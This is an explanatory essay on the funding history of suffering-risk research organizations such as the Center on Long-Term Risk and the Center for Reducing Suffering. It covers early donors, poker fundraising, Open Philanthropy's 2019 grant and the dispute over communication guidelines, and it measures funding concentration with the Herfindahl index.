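# How suffering-risk organizations have been funded, and why their funding base is narrow

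## What suffering-risk organizations are and what a narrow funding base means

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of a future event that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. The main research organization on the subject is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London. CLR's *S-risks* (2017), which began as a conference talk, defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. It describes s-risks as roughly as bad as factory farming for each victim, but with far more victims.

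DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* imagines a civilization spread across many star systems that does its computing with digital minds. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer. If they can, and it is hard to build minds that do the work without suffering, whoever is in charge may not make the effort, much as slaveholders permitted suffering because they gave their victims little moral weight. Astronomical numbers of minds would then suffer as a side effect of ordinary economic activity. Other scenarios involve deliberate cruelty, conflict between AI systems with different goals, or wild animals on other planets.

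Few donors are likely to fund this work, partly because the case for it depends on several beliefs at once. DiGiovanni lists three: that people today can and should influence the long-term future, that preventing intense suffering is one of the most important ways to do so, and that the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst outcomes. Someone who doubts any of these has a reason to give elsewhere. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, for example, takes the long-term future very seriously but concentrates on extinction, partly because it guesses in *‘S-risks’* that worse outcomes are much less likely.

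### Who works on s-risks and what the money buys

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, names only two organizations that focus primarily on s-risk research.

CLR, the older one, started in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. The Swiss charity Effective Altruism Foundation housed it until an independent UK charity took over at the end of 2021. It mainly studies how advanced AI systems might come into conflict and how training can give a model a malicious character. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry by Pablo and Leo (2020). CRS works on s-risks in general and on suffering-focused ethics, the family of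 moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering.

Other groups do work that is relevant to s-risks, though reducing them is not their purpose. Some research on AI safety lowers the chance of both extinction and mass suffering, as does some research on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate and avoid costly conflict. CLR and CRS's funding is therefore only part of the money that helps reduce s-risks, the part that depends on somebody caring about s-risks in particular.

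Most of the money pays for people's time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists researchers, a summer fellowship that took four fellows that year, computing for experiments, and the CLR Fund, which makes small grants to outside researchers and groups. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff, an introductory fellowship and outreach. When funding falls, an organization like this can cut little besides salaries and jobs, and it loses years of specialized knowledge when a researcher leaves.

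Neither organization has much to sell. CRS gives away its books and essays, as it told prospective donors (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). CLR's legal purposes include publishing the useful results of its research to the general public (Charity Commission, *Governing document*). The intended beneficiaries, beings who may exist centuries from now, cannot pay fees. Nonprofits in general tend to rely more on donations the more their services benefit everyone at once, according to earlier work cited in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016).

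Suffering-risk organizations also lack public contracts. A government agency would need some reason to pay for protecting minds that do not exist yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists only private funders. They are individual donors and four institutions: Community Foundation Ireland, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, and Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

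The remaining source of money is the public, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has partly chosen to limit its appeal there. The 2017 talk raised the worry that s-risks might be "just too weird" to attract enough funding, and answered that AI safety had been ridiculed ten years earlier but had since gained serious backers. But in its appeal for 2023, CLR wrote that it considered raising the salience of s-risks potentially harmful, and that much of its research therefore stayed unpublished. It conceded that this made an informative public review of its progress difficult. Small donors with no connection to CLR therefore have little evidence by which to judge it. The donors best placed to do so are those who already know its staff or have read its internal drafts, probably a small group.

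Caution about publicity only partly explains the narrow funding base. CRS publishes freely, runs a newsletter and plans videos, and individual donors provide all its income. Yet it was still appealing for enough money to employ about three people.

### Runway, reserves and restricted gifts

Runway is the number of months an organization can cover its planned spending with the money it has. A charity with £600,000 that plans to spend £50,000 a month has a runway of 12 months. It can lengthen this by raising money or by spending less, so a longer runway is not always a good sign. If the charity cuts its budget to £40,000 a month, the same £600,000 lasts 15 months.

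The Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025) contains the accounting rules for UK charities in force since January 2026; accounts for earlier years follow earlier editions. The rules divide a charity's money into two main classes. The trustees, who are the charity's board, can spend unrestricted funds on any of its purposes. They must spend restricted funds on the particular purpose set by the donor or the fundraising appeal, and may be in breach of trust if they don't. For example, a charity cannot use a gift made solely for grants to outside researchers to pay its own staff, even when their salaries are in doubt.

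Unrestricted money can look restricted in two cases. Trustees may set aside some of it for a project, which makes it a designated fund, but they can change their minds later. A donor may also express a wish that falls short of a legal condition. That gift remains unrestricted, and the accounts will show it as money the trustees were free to spend as they liked.

A charity's reserves are the unrestricted funds that it can freely spend. *Charity reserves*, the Charity Commission's guidance for trustees in England and Wales, excludes buildings that the charity uses and money that the trustees have set aside for essential future spending. It prescribes no single correct level. Holding too much leaves donations idle, and holding too little raises the risk of a sudden closure. Trustees should set the target partly by how reliable each source of income is, and the Commission expects them to act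 when reserves fall short, for example by raising money or finding a wider range of funders. CLR aims to hold 12 months of reserves.

In accounting, a related party is a person or organization with close enough ties to a charity that dealings between them need disclosure. Trustees are related parties, and so are their close relatives and any organization that they control or significantly influence. A shared board member can create such a tie. The actual relationship counts, whatever its legal form. Charities disclose these dealings because related parties may make deals that strangers would not, or make them on different terms. Disclosure does not imply that anyone did anything wrong.

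Charities can disclose less about donations from related parties than about other dealings with them. If a related party gives money without conditions that would significantly change what the charity does, the charity may report only the total of all such gifts, without showing how much each party gave.

### Measuring concentration

Funding concentration is the extent to which an organization's income comes from few sources. The usual measure is the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, which economists devised for trade and industry and which, according to Chikoto and colleagues, researchers have applied to nonprofits since 1991. Write each funder's share of income as a fraction, square the fractions and add them up:

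H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. With a single funder, H is 1. With N equal funders, each share is 1/N, so H is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. The Nonprofit Open Data Collective's guide to the index lists these values as the two ends of its range. So 1/H can serve as an effective number of funders, which is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

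A hypothetical charity gets 60%, 25% and 15% of its income from three funders. Its H is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, and 1/H is about 2.2, so its funding is about as concentrated as that of a charity with 2.2 equal funders.

The result depends on what counts as a single source. Chikoto and colleagues count types of income, such as government grants or membership dues, and show how grouping can mislead. One of their hypothetical organizations receives $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another receives $25, $25 and $50. Both score 0.50 if the first two amounts are combined, but the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.375 if all three are kept separate.

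For s-risk organizations, H should be calculated from each funder's share of income rather than each income type's share. Nearly all their income is donations, so H by income type would be close to 1 and would not show anything unusual. Bridgespan (2025), a consultancy for nonprofits, found that most small and midsize American nonprofits also depend on one main category of income. Calculating H by funder requires knowing each donor's share, because "individual donors" could mean three hundred people giving similar amounts or one person giving nearly everything. Counting funders separately can also understate concentration if their money comes from the same source. If the 60% funder and the 25% funder in the invented example were two foundations spending the same family's fortune, they should be counted as one, making the shares 85% and 15%. H would rise to 0.745, or about 1.3 effective funders.

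### Three kinds of narrowness

A funding base can be narrow because it has **few donors**, and H measures this kind of narrowness. Suppose the invented charity spends exactly what it receives and holds 12 months of spending in reserve. If the 15% funder leaves and nothing else changes, the reserves cover the gap for 80 months. If the 60% funder leaves, they cover it for 20 months, though the trustees will probably start cutting spending well before the reserves run out.

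A large funder can also influence an organization while still supporting it. Staff know which grant pays for most of their posts and may drift towards projects they expect its donor to like, even if the grant has no legal restrictions. This influence would not appear in the accounts. The Center for Reducing Suffering states on its *Transparency* page that donations do not influence its aims. An organization can keep to that more easily if losing any one donor would not force it to close.

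A narrow funding base can also have an advantage. Different sources of money require different fundraising skills, and a team of three that spends its autumn courting forty small donors can't use that time for research. Studies of whether concentrated funding harms nonprofits in general have found mixed results.

**Donors whose wealth rises and falls together.** Chikoto and colleagues trace the case for diverse funding to portfolio theory, the branch of finance that explains why an investor should hold assets that do not all fall at once. The same arithmetic works for donors. Assume that every funder's giving varies from year to year by the same percentage, with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two funders is ρ. The variance of the charity's total income, relative to its expected size, is then

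σ² × [H + ρ(1 − H)]

When the funders are independent, ρ is 0 and only H matters. In the invented example, the typical swing in income (the square root of the variance) is then about a third smaller than with a single funder. If all three funders instead hold most of their wealth in technology shares or cryptocurrency, so that ρ is 0.8, the bracket rises from 0.445 to 0.889. The swing is then only about 6% smaller than with a single funder, even though H has not changed.

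A fall in the market then affects all of the charity's funding sources within the same few months. It also affects other charities with the same donors, so they all look for replacement money at the same time. Reserves help only if the charity has kept them out of the same assets. The Charity Commission advises trustees to hold reserves in a form they can readily turn into cash, and warns that shares carry a greater risk of loss.

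A funder's director may sit on the board of a charity that the funder supports, or a charity's former staff may go on to run the fund that supports it. The danger is a conflict of interest, since the same person has a say in both giving and receiving the money. Disclosure lets outsiders see the tie, but it doesn't show whether the grant was a good one.

A narrow funding base also provides fewer independent opinions of an organization. When a stranger funds it, other donors learn that somebody without a stake in it looked and was persuaded. A grant from a former colleague tells them less, because funder and organization probably share assumptions about which risks matter and which research is promising, and neither is well placed to notice if those assumptions are wrong. When funders have personal ties to a charity, it may also lose a trustee and a funder in the same month after a single quarrel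 or resignation.

Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. Baumann, who co-founded CRS, was also on CLR's board in 2022. CLR keeps much of its research private, so a funder with no personal connection to it would often not have read the work.

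## Volunteers and early private donors, 2011 to 2018

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland, according to the history attached to its appeal for 2023. The students belonged to the effective altruism movement, which was then young and tiny and tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland* describes an early weekend camp that drew around 30 people, some from Britain, Ireland and Canada.

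Much of the early thinking about future suffering came from Brian Tomasik, a Microsoft employee who had been publishing essays on ethics online since 2006. On 11 July 2013 he opened a Facebook poll to name a new organization to research the subject, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) started that month, and in October Tomasik left Microsoft to concentrate on research. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that FRI had no expenses in 2013 because volunteers did all the work. In 2014 it spent $28,422.

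FRI's money passed through other organizations from the start. Two associations in Basel ran the work at first. One was GBS Switzerland, a local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation. The foundation's *Effective Altruism* announces a joint project on the subject with the Swiss chapter. The other association was Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). It obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland, so some major early donors gave to it instead, and it hired some of the staff.

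The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), chartered in July 2015, replaced both GBS Switzerland and EACH. GBS Switzerland handed over its activities and funds that November, and EACH dissolved in December. FRI was formally a separate Swiss association, but EAF managed all its finances. Outsiders could look up FRI's accounts separately until 2017, but from 2018 those accounts were part of EAF's general accounts.

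### What the research cost

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and its predecessors passed most of their money on to other charities. Donors in Switzerland could name a charity abroad, give through them and claim a tax deduction. These grants made up 62% of the CHF 795,369 that the two associations allocated in 2014, and 65% of the CHF 1,119,338 that they and EAF spent in 2015. None of that money was available for research, so the table below leaves it out. The figures for 2014 to 2016 come from EAF's transparency page, and those for 2018 come from the plans EAF posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

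| Year | What the figures measure | All of the organization's own projects (CHF) | FRI and related research (CHF) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Donations allocated | 300,434 | 29,204 | 10% |
| 2015 | Spending | 391,271 | 72,261 | 18% |
| 2016 | Donations received | 1,250,293 | 491,016 | 39% |
| 2018 | Planned spending | 953,679 | 318,188 | 33% |

The rows measure different things, so they show only a rough trend. Still, research on future suffering grew from a minor activity into the largest item in the 2018 budget.

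The Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* records donations of CHF 565,148, including some money EAF classed as other income, and operating expenses of CHF 245,154. Pay was the largest expense, at about CHF 105,000. Travel and accommodation cost about CHF 56,000, and rent less than CHF 6,000. FRI ended the year with a surplus of CHF 315,703, enough to cover another 15 months at the same rate of spending.

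### Who the donors were

Nearly all the early donors were private individuals. In 2013 individuals gave 93% of GBS Switzerland's income, and membership fees supplied the rest. Many supporters had pledged a fixed percentage of their income to effective charities. In December 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk still listed donors who had made such pledges first among its sources of funding. These pledges give a charity fairly steady income, but the amount depends on what supporters earn, and many people in a student movement earn little.

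Professional poker players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*. REG was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) that asked players to pledge a share of their income. Its donors included Martin Jacobson, the 2014 world champion. EAF's *Annual Review 2017* names several others, including Ben Pollak, who gave $105,000 after finishing third in the 2017 world championship. Boeree and Kurganov won a team event the same year and gave away half of the $273,964 prize.

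REG raised money from poker for a list of recommended charities, and most of it did not go to s-risk research. By the Effective Altruism Foundation's count, REG has raised over $14 million that players would not otherwise have given, including more than $6 million against global poverty, more than $3 million for animals and more than $3.5 million for reducing risks from new technologies. Some of the money for technology risks also went to institutes other than s-risk organizations. For example, the poker site PokerStars gave about $230,000 in 2017 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which both studied dangers from AI.

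Some poker money reached the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) itself. According to a note in its *Review of Fundraising Activities of EAF in 2018*, EAF revised REG's totals for 2014 and 2015 to exclude donations to REG or EAF, so the original totals must have included such gifts. EAF did not state there how large they were or how much of the money reached FRI.

Poker was also a narrow source of funding. EAF wrote in its plans for 2018 that most of the money came from a few large gifts by "high rollers", and that extra effort no longer raised much more. Attempts to copy the model in e-sports, daily fantasy sports, consulting and finance had failed.

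EAF's review of 2017 and its plans for 2017 to 2019 identify no cryptocurrency donor to its own budget. In 2018 its staff spent about 100 hours looking for donors in the blockchain community and another 100 among wealthy Germans, then gave up on both. They also advised major donors, whom they expected to give $10–20 million to effective charities in 2018. EAF left this sum out of its fundraising results because it thought the donors would probably have given nearly all of it anyway.

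Institutions provided very little of the funding. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety, made a grant to Kaj Sotala, a researcher at FRI. EAF received $30,000 from the Animal Welfare Fund in April 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation*, but that fund exists to help animals.

At the end of 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote in its plans for 2019 that it relied on "a very small number of donors for 80% of our funding" and wanted to diversify. It did not say how many donors there were. If there were five, each giving 16%, and every other donor gave too little to affect H, then H would be about 0.13, equivalent to roughly eight equal funders. If the five gave unequal amounts, or if there were only three, the effective number of funders would be lower. So the funding base was already narrow before any large foundation or endowment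 took an interest in s-risks.

### How the shared budget worked

A donor could earmark a gift for one of EAF's projects or leave the choice to EAF. In 2016 the projects were FRI, REG, outreach for effective altruism, and Sentience Politics, which campaigned for animals. Donors left CHF 877,918 unrestricted that year, and EAF assigned about half of it, CHF 438,622, to FRI. Donors earmarked a further CHF 372,375, but only CHF 52,394 of that for FRI. The gifts earmarked for FRI would have covered about a fifth of its spending that year.

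EAF divided the unrestricted money according to donors' interests and preferences, the board's view of which projects were most effective, and how much more money each project could use. The board's president, Lukas Gloor, and another member, David Althaus, wrote the paper on s-risks that FRI published in September 2016.

A gift earmarked for another project could still increase FRI's funding. Suppose the board planned to give outreach CHF 280,000 of unrestricted money, and a donor then earmarked CHF 50,000 for outreach. The board could spend the gift as the donor wished, cut outreach's unrestricted share to CHF 230,000 and move the difference to FRI. Outreach would still receive CHF 280,000, and s-risk research would gain CHF 50,000. EAF's *Our plans for 2017* warned donors that EAF might shift the resources freed by an earmarked gift, and argued that every project benefited from the flexibility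 of a collective budget. A year later, EAF added that earmarking would still often make a difference, especially for activities it would otherwise cut first, such as its work on development aid.

The projects also shared an office and an operations team. In 2014 the associations recorded general accounting and fundraising under "Movement Building & Operations", so the modest sum shown for research excluded some of the support the researchers received.

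Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which EAF housed from 2017, was outside the shared budget and funded only by earmarked gifts. Going into 2018, it had CHF 15,000 in reserve, about one month of spending, and sought another CHF 160,000. FRI had CHF 417,281, or 16 months of spending, and sought CHF 60,000. The comparison is a little unfair because the wild-animal project had run under its own name for only about half a year and had little time to build reserves. But FRI's subject was at least as strange to ordinary donors, and without unrestricted money it might have started each year in a similar position.

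The arrangement let FRI hire researchers and build reserves before any specialist funder existed. FRI could also study questions that had no obvious funder. In 2017, for instance, it published Caspar Oesterheld's long paper on whether agents in different parts of a multiverse could cooperate simply because they reason alike. A donor who had come to EAF through poker or an introductory talk may have helped pay for the paper without having heard of it.

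### What the shared budget hid

These figures don't show how much donors gave because they cared about s-risks. For 2016, the lowest plausible amount is the CHF 52,394 that they earmarked for FRI. The highest is well above the CHF 491,016 that FRI received in gifts, since some donors who cared about s-risks may have been happy for their money to fund outreach, hoping it would win over more people.

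The low figure is probably an underestimate. Donors who agreed with the board had little reason to earmark their gifts, because the board would favour FRI anyway. EAF also considered these donors' preferences when it divided the money. This would mean that there was less cross-subsidy than the accounts suggest, and that the large unrestricted gifts were to some extent meant for s-risk work.

EAF's plans for 2018 are some evidence against the idea that its supporters were mainly waiting to fund s-risk research. EAF thought its regular donors were unlikely to completely close the funding gaps for community work and for FRI, whose gap was the smallest of the four. It gave the same donors a 40% chance of closing the gap for its fundraising work, which was more than twice as large as FRI's. However, FRI's comfortable reserves may have made its gap look less urgent.

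In November 2018, EAF opened a fund solely for s-risk grants, later renamed the CLR Fund, which was a more direct test of donors' interest in s-risk work. *Launching the EAF Fund* reports that the fund held $68,638 on 27 November, after two initial grants of $26,000 and $27,450. EAF expected to grant between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year, and hoped to raise the money from individual effective altruists, poker professionals and perhaps other large donors. The test was still imperfect, because the fund had previously been called the "REG Fund" and a matching campaign for poker players was still using that name.

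EAF itself sometimes lost track of its money. In July 2017 it overestimated its own funds and planned too optimistically as a result. It corrected the error in August and blamed the complexity of its finances, which involved four currencies, tax exemption in five countries and large sums passing through to other charities. Outsiders would have had little chance of working out which donors funded which projects.

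### Dropping the other projects

EAF had already begun to shrink. It had doubled its staff to the equivalent of about 25 full-time posts in 2016, decided that it had grown too fast, and ended 2017 with 18.5. Sentience Politics became independent in 2017, and its research arm became a separate organization, the Sentience Institute. The wild-animal project left EAF in a merger in 2019. In its plans for 2019, EAF announced that it was handing most of its community building to other groups and would not expand its fundraising for other charities. According to CLR's history, the many side projects ended in 2019, when the organization began to focus exclusively on research.

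EAF gave a financial reason as well as a strategic one. Its old fundraising methods suited established charities, but it now wanted to support individual scholars, small research groups and little-known organizations. It listed its slowness to act on this as one of its mistakes of 2018. Promising talks with major philanthropists had mostly been unsuccessful.

The break was more gradual than CLR's summary suggests. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) stopped actively promoting REG only in 2021, and it forwarded tax-deductible gifts until late that year. But these activities raised money for other charities. The projects that had shared unrestricted gifts with FRI were leaving or winding down, and in March 2020 EAF renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (Effective Altruism Foundation, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, 2020).

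EAF also stopped letting most donors earmark gifts for particular projects, with possible exceptions for large gifts, and stopped keeping accounts by project. For a short time, this made it harder than ever to tell how much money went to s-risk work. That mattered less as EAF's other work disappeared, because a gift to EAF became in practice a gift to s-risk research.

EAF's large donors did not leave immediately. Its 2019 budget was $925,000, somewhat above the CHF 816,000 it had planned for 2018 excluding the wild-animal project. The dollar and the franc were worth about the same at the time. EAF held $1.4 million in reserves, or 18 months of spending, and told undecided donors that its improved finances were a reason to give elsewhere that year. This suggests that the few people who provided most of its income either already cared about s-risks or trusted EAF's judgment. It is weaker evidence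 about smaller supporters, and most of the reserves dated from years when EAF's work still appealed to people interested in poverty or animals.

Donors who wanted to fund s-risk work had few alternatives to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose *Donation Recommendations 2018* called it the only organization dedicated to the subject. Because EAF had a small budget and few large supporters, one new funder could make a large difference. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant of $1 million over two years was worth more than half of EAF's annual budget.

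## Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant and its limited engagement since

Open Philanthropy gives away money chiefly on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In July 2019 it became the first large grantmaker to support the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) s-risk research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* (2019), the grant was $1,000,000 over two years for some of EAF's research and general operations. Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

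The announcement was unenthusiastic for a grant of that size. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the value of preventing suffering, but that "speculative and suffering-focused" work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", though it felt unambiguously positive about some unnamed projects. EAF's staff reviewed this text before publication.

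A major purpose of the grant was to change how people in the field approached longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy wanted EAF and its other grantees to put more emphasis on goals shared by people with different values. Preventing wars between AI systems is a plausible example, since it appeals both to people who hope for a flourishing future and to those who mainly fear a terrible one. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, stated the same purpose in its own notice of the grant.

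Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community. It could have put the grant under risks from AI, because EAF's research that year was mainly about conflicts involving advanced AI systems. The choice suggests Open Philanthropy cared at least as much about EAF's relations with the rest of the movement as about its research.

EAF planned to spend $994,000 in 2020. If half of the grant fell in that year and income matched spending, Open Philanthropy supplied about half of EAF's income. A 50% share alone adds 0.25 to H, so EAF would have had at most about four effective funders, however many small donors it had. The rough estimate for 2018 was about eight. EAF's income had probably become more concentrated, even though it had gained a new kind of donor.

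### What each side asked of the other

In the same months, EAF and Beckstead were working on guidelines for discussing the far future. EAF's managers wrote the first version of theirs in March 2019. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked people concerned about future suffering to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, preferably without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They feared that a reader who came to expect a bad future and believed that good ends justify any means might try to cause human extinction. They asked anyone who still wanted to discuss the deeper questions to include some of the best arguments against their own position, and to choose honesty over cooperation where the two conflicted.

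They were also thinking about funding. They expected cooperation to bring "increased access to large donors", joint retreats with leading AI researchers and advice from senior people. A reputation for extremism would make large donors harder to attract.

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* in response to EAF's guidelines, according to Vollmer and colleagues. He asked organizations that write mostly about extinction and similar catastrophes to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also asked them to mention ways to prevent astronomical harms when the audience was receptive. He put that last request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. Open Philanthropy endorsed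 the document as an organization, as did 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Both documents circulated privately at first. EAF published them in December 2019 with its plans for 2020, and admitted that it should have done so sooner.

### A condition or an agreement

Beckstead investigated the grant, wrote one of the two guidelines documents and contributed to the other. In the latter, Vollmer and colleagues credit him with a set of examples showing which violent acts they meant to rule out. In its plans for 2020, EAF said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited Open Philanthropy's grant as an example of that interest.

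This does not prove that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines. Neither set of guidelines mentions the grant, and Open Philanthropy's announcement does not mention the guidelines.

The allegation that the grant was conditional comes from Simon Knutsson, a philosopher and former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Knutsson (2019) wrote that he gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager, whom he did not name, that the grant might not have gone ahead if EAF had not written its guidelines. This account is second-hand, and it does not establish whether Open Philanthropy demanded the guidelines or was simply reassured by them.

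Knutsson also quotes a message that Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, sent him on 18 July 2019 with links to both documents. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and accepted that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, he wrote, EAF had been able to comment on important material at 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that EAF hosted in May. Torges did not list money among these gains in the passage that Knutsson quotes.

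Knutsson then emailed Open Philanthropy to ask whether the grant was "explicitly or implicitly conditioned" on the guidelines, and he published his emails in November 2019. By his account, a communications officer replied that the funder had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson put similar questions to Torges, who told him that he could not share further information and later that EAF did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. Either organization could easily have denied a condition if there was none, but Knutsson had already accused both in public, and many funders would decline to discuss a grant with a critic in that position.

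The wording of EAF's guidelines at the time of the grant is also uncertain. Knutsson had access only to a September 2019 version, which he believed EAF had softened after he criticized the July version. EAF declined to give him the earlier text.

On this evidence, EAF and Beckstead agreed to change how their communities wrote, and the grant was part of the same improvement in relations. The grant may have carried a formal condition, but none is documented. One may not have been needed, since EAF could read in the announcement what its new funder hoped for, and the grant would need renewing in two years.

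There is more direct testimony that EAF set a condition for the researchers it paid. Knutsson understood from Torges that the guidelines were binding on EAF's employees and grantees. He also wrote that he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them. EAF's written text only "encourages" people to comply, so the claim that the guidelines were binding also depends on his account. If he was right, the narrow funding base increased the pressure to comply, because an s-risk researcher who turned down EAF's terms had few other specialist funders to approach. Knutsson left rather than follow the guidelines, and on 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did.

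### The dispute over fairness

Until December, some supporters had seen EAF's guidelines but not Beckstead's. One reader of EAF's plans for 2020 commented that EAF's guidelines had looked like a fairly one-sided compromise "in return for grants". The reader was pleased to learn that Beckstead had written guidelines too, but still thought the trade was uneven, because people with suffering-focused views had to stress moral uncertainty, cite arguments against themselves and tone down their criticism of opposing views, while the other side only had to mention outcomes it already considered terrible. Someone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics might therefore see the deal as a loss, even if it brought s-risks more attention and money.

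EAF replied that the two sets of recommendations were fairly similar, since both asked people to mention uncertainty and the other side's main arguments while representing their own views honestly. It thought balanced writing would also persuade more people within effective altruism. Most of the community members it had consulted favoured the arrangement, and EAF promised to reassess it at the end of 2020 and drop it if necessary. Elsewhere in the plans, EAF conceded that it had not sought feedback systematically enough.

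The texts partly support each side. Beckstead did ask for more than a mention of bad outcomes, because he wanted writers to expose their own moral assumptions. But only EAF asked its side to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting opposing arguments, and only EAF suggested leaving a central claim out of public writing. The reader partly accepted EAF's answer, granting that the arrangement might still be fair.

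The reader also suggested that EAF work on s-risks and a second organization promote suffering-focused views, and noted that there had already been talk of creating the second. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which opened the next year, took up both. Because only individuals fund it, CRS has not had to satisfy a large institution about how it presents its ethics.

### Later grants

The 2019 grant appears to be the only one that Open Philanthropy has made to EAF, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or CRS for work on s-risks. Neither CLR nor CRS is known to have received a grant in its own name from Open Philanthropy, including since it became Coefficient Giving, though an unpublished grant is possible. The 2019 grant to EAF would explain why CLR lists Open Philanthropy among its funders.

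EAF itself received four more grants, all for other subjects. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $15,358 to research policies on development aid in Europe. Open Philanthropy added $375,000 that October for research and advocacy in the same field, and another $697,268 in January 2022. EAF had some standing in this area because its ballot initiative had led the city of Zurich to raise its annual aid budget from $3 million to $8 million. The last grant, in April 2022, was $200,000 for policy work on biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy categorized as pandemic preparedness.

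These later grants total $1,287,626, more than the s-risk grant. Adding up all of Open Philanthropy's payments to EAF gives about $2.29 million, more than double the amount granted for s-risks.

### Compared with other longtermist groups

Open Philanthropy made much larger grants in early 2019 to other groups concerned with the long-term future. The largest, $55 million, went to Georgetown University for a new research centre on security and technology. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's local groups and conferences, received $2,756,250, and Good Ventures recorded a further grant of $1,755,921 to CEA that September.

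The gap persisted in later years. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists at least $20 million in grants on risks from AI for March and April 2022 alone. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy gave CEA $4.7 million. The table compares some of these grants with EAF's.

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EAF, s-risk research and operations | July 2019, over two years | $1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Early 2019 | $4,795,803 |
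| CEA | 2019, two grants | $4,512,171 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Early 2019 | $2,652,500 |
| Atlas Fellowship, a programme for students | March 2022 | $5,000,000 |
| Projects on aligning deep learning systems | April 2022 | $16,604,737 |
| CEA | January 2023 | $4,700,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety | 2025, over three years | $25,649,888 |

The amounts are not yearly rates, and some recipients were much bigger than EAF. EAF's 2019 grant was fairly large for an organization of its size, and the sum was small largely because EAF was small. Funding differed more afterwards, when CEA kept receiving millions and s-risk research apparently received nothing.

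Personal ties may have played a part in this. Knutsson points out that Beckstead and Zabel were both trustees of CEA when they investigated EAF's grant. The people judging EAF for its largest prospective funder therefore helped lead a neighbouring organization with different views about which futures mattered most. This does not show that CEA's grants were undeserved or that anyone treated EAF unfairly.

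### Why Open Philanthropy has given so little

Open Philanthropy's only known public explanation of its attitude toward s-risk work is its 2019 grant announcement. There it explained its ambivalence up to that point by saying that badly communicated work on s-risks could be counterproductive. It did not say that this concern would rule out future grants.

That doubt also does not easily explain everything since. EAF changed how it communicated, and CLR remained cautious about publicity. If careless publicity had been the only obstacle, this should have made a second grant more likely. The funder may have remained worried, or it may have come to think the research was worth less than the alternatives.

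Different values probably explain part of this limited engagement. Open Philanthropy mentioned EAF's focus on suffering as a reason for caution, although it also said that it shared the value of preventing suffering. The disagreement is about how much weight to give suffering against the good things a long future might contain. Beckstead argued in his doctoral thesis that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if humanity may survive for millions of years or more. Someone who accepts this can still want to prevent s-risks, but will usually give priority to preventing extinction. Open Philanthropy has not said that it turned down s-risk work for this reason.

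Open Philanthropy may also believe that its other grants already reduce s-risks. Beckstead listed failures to align AI and conflicts between AI systems among the possible causes of a flawed future. This is again an inference, but a funder spending tens of millions of dollars on AI safety could reasonably expect some of that money to prevent mass suffering as well, without funding an organization devoted to it.

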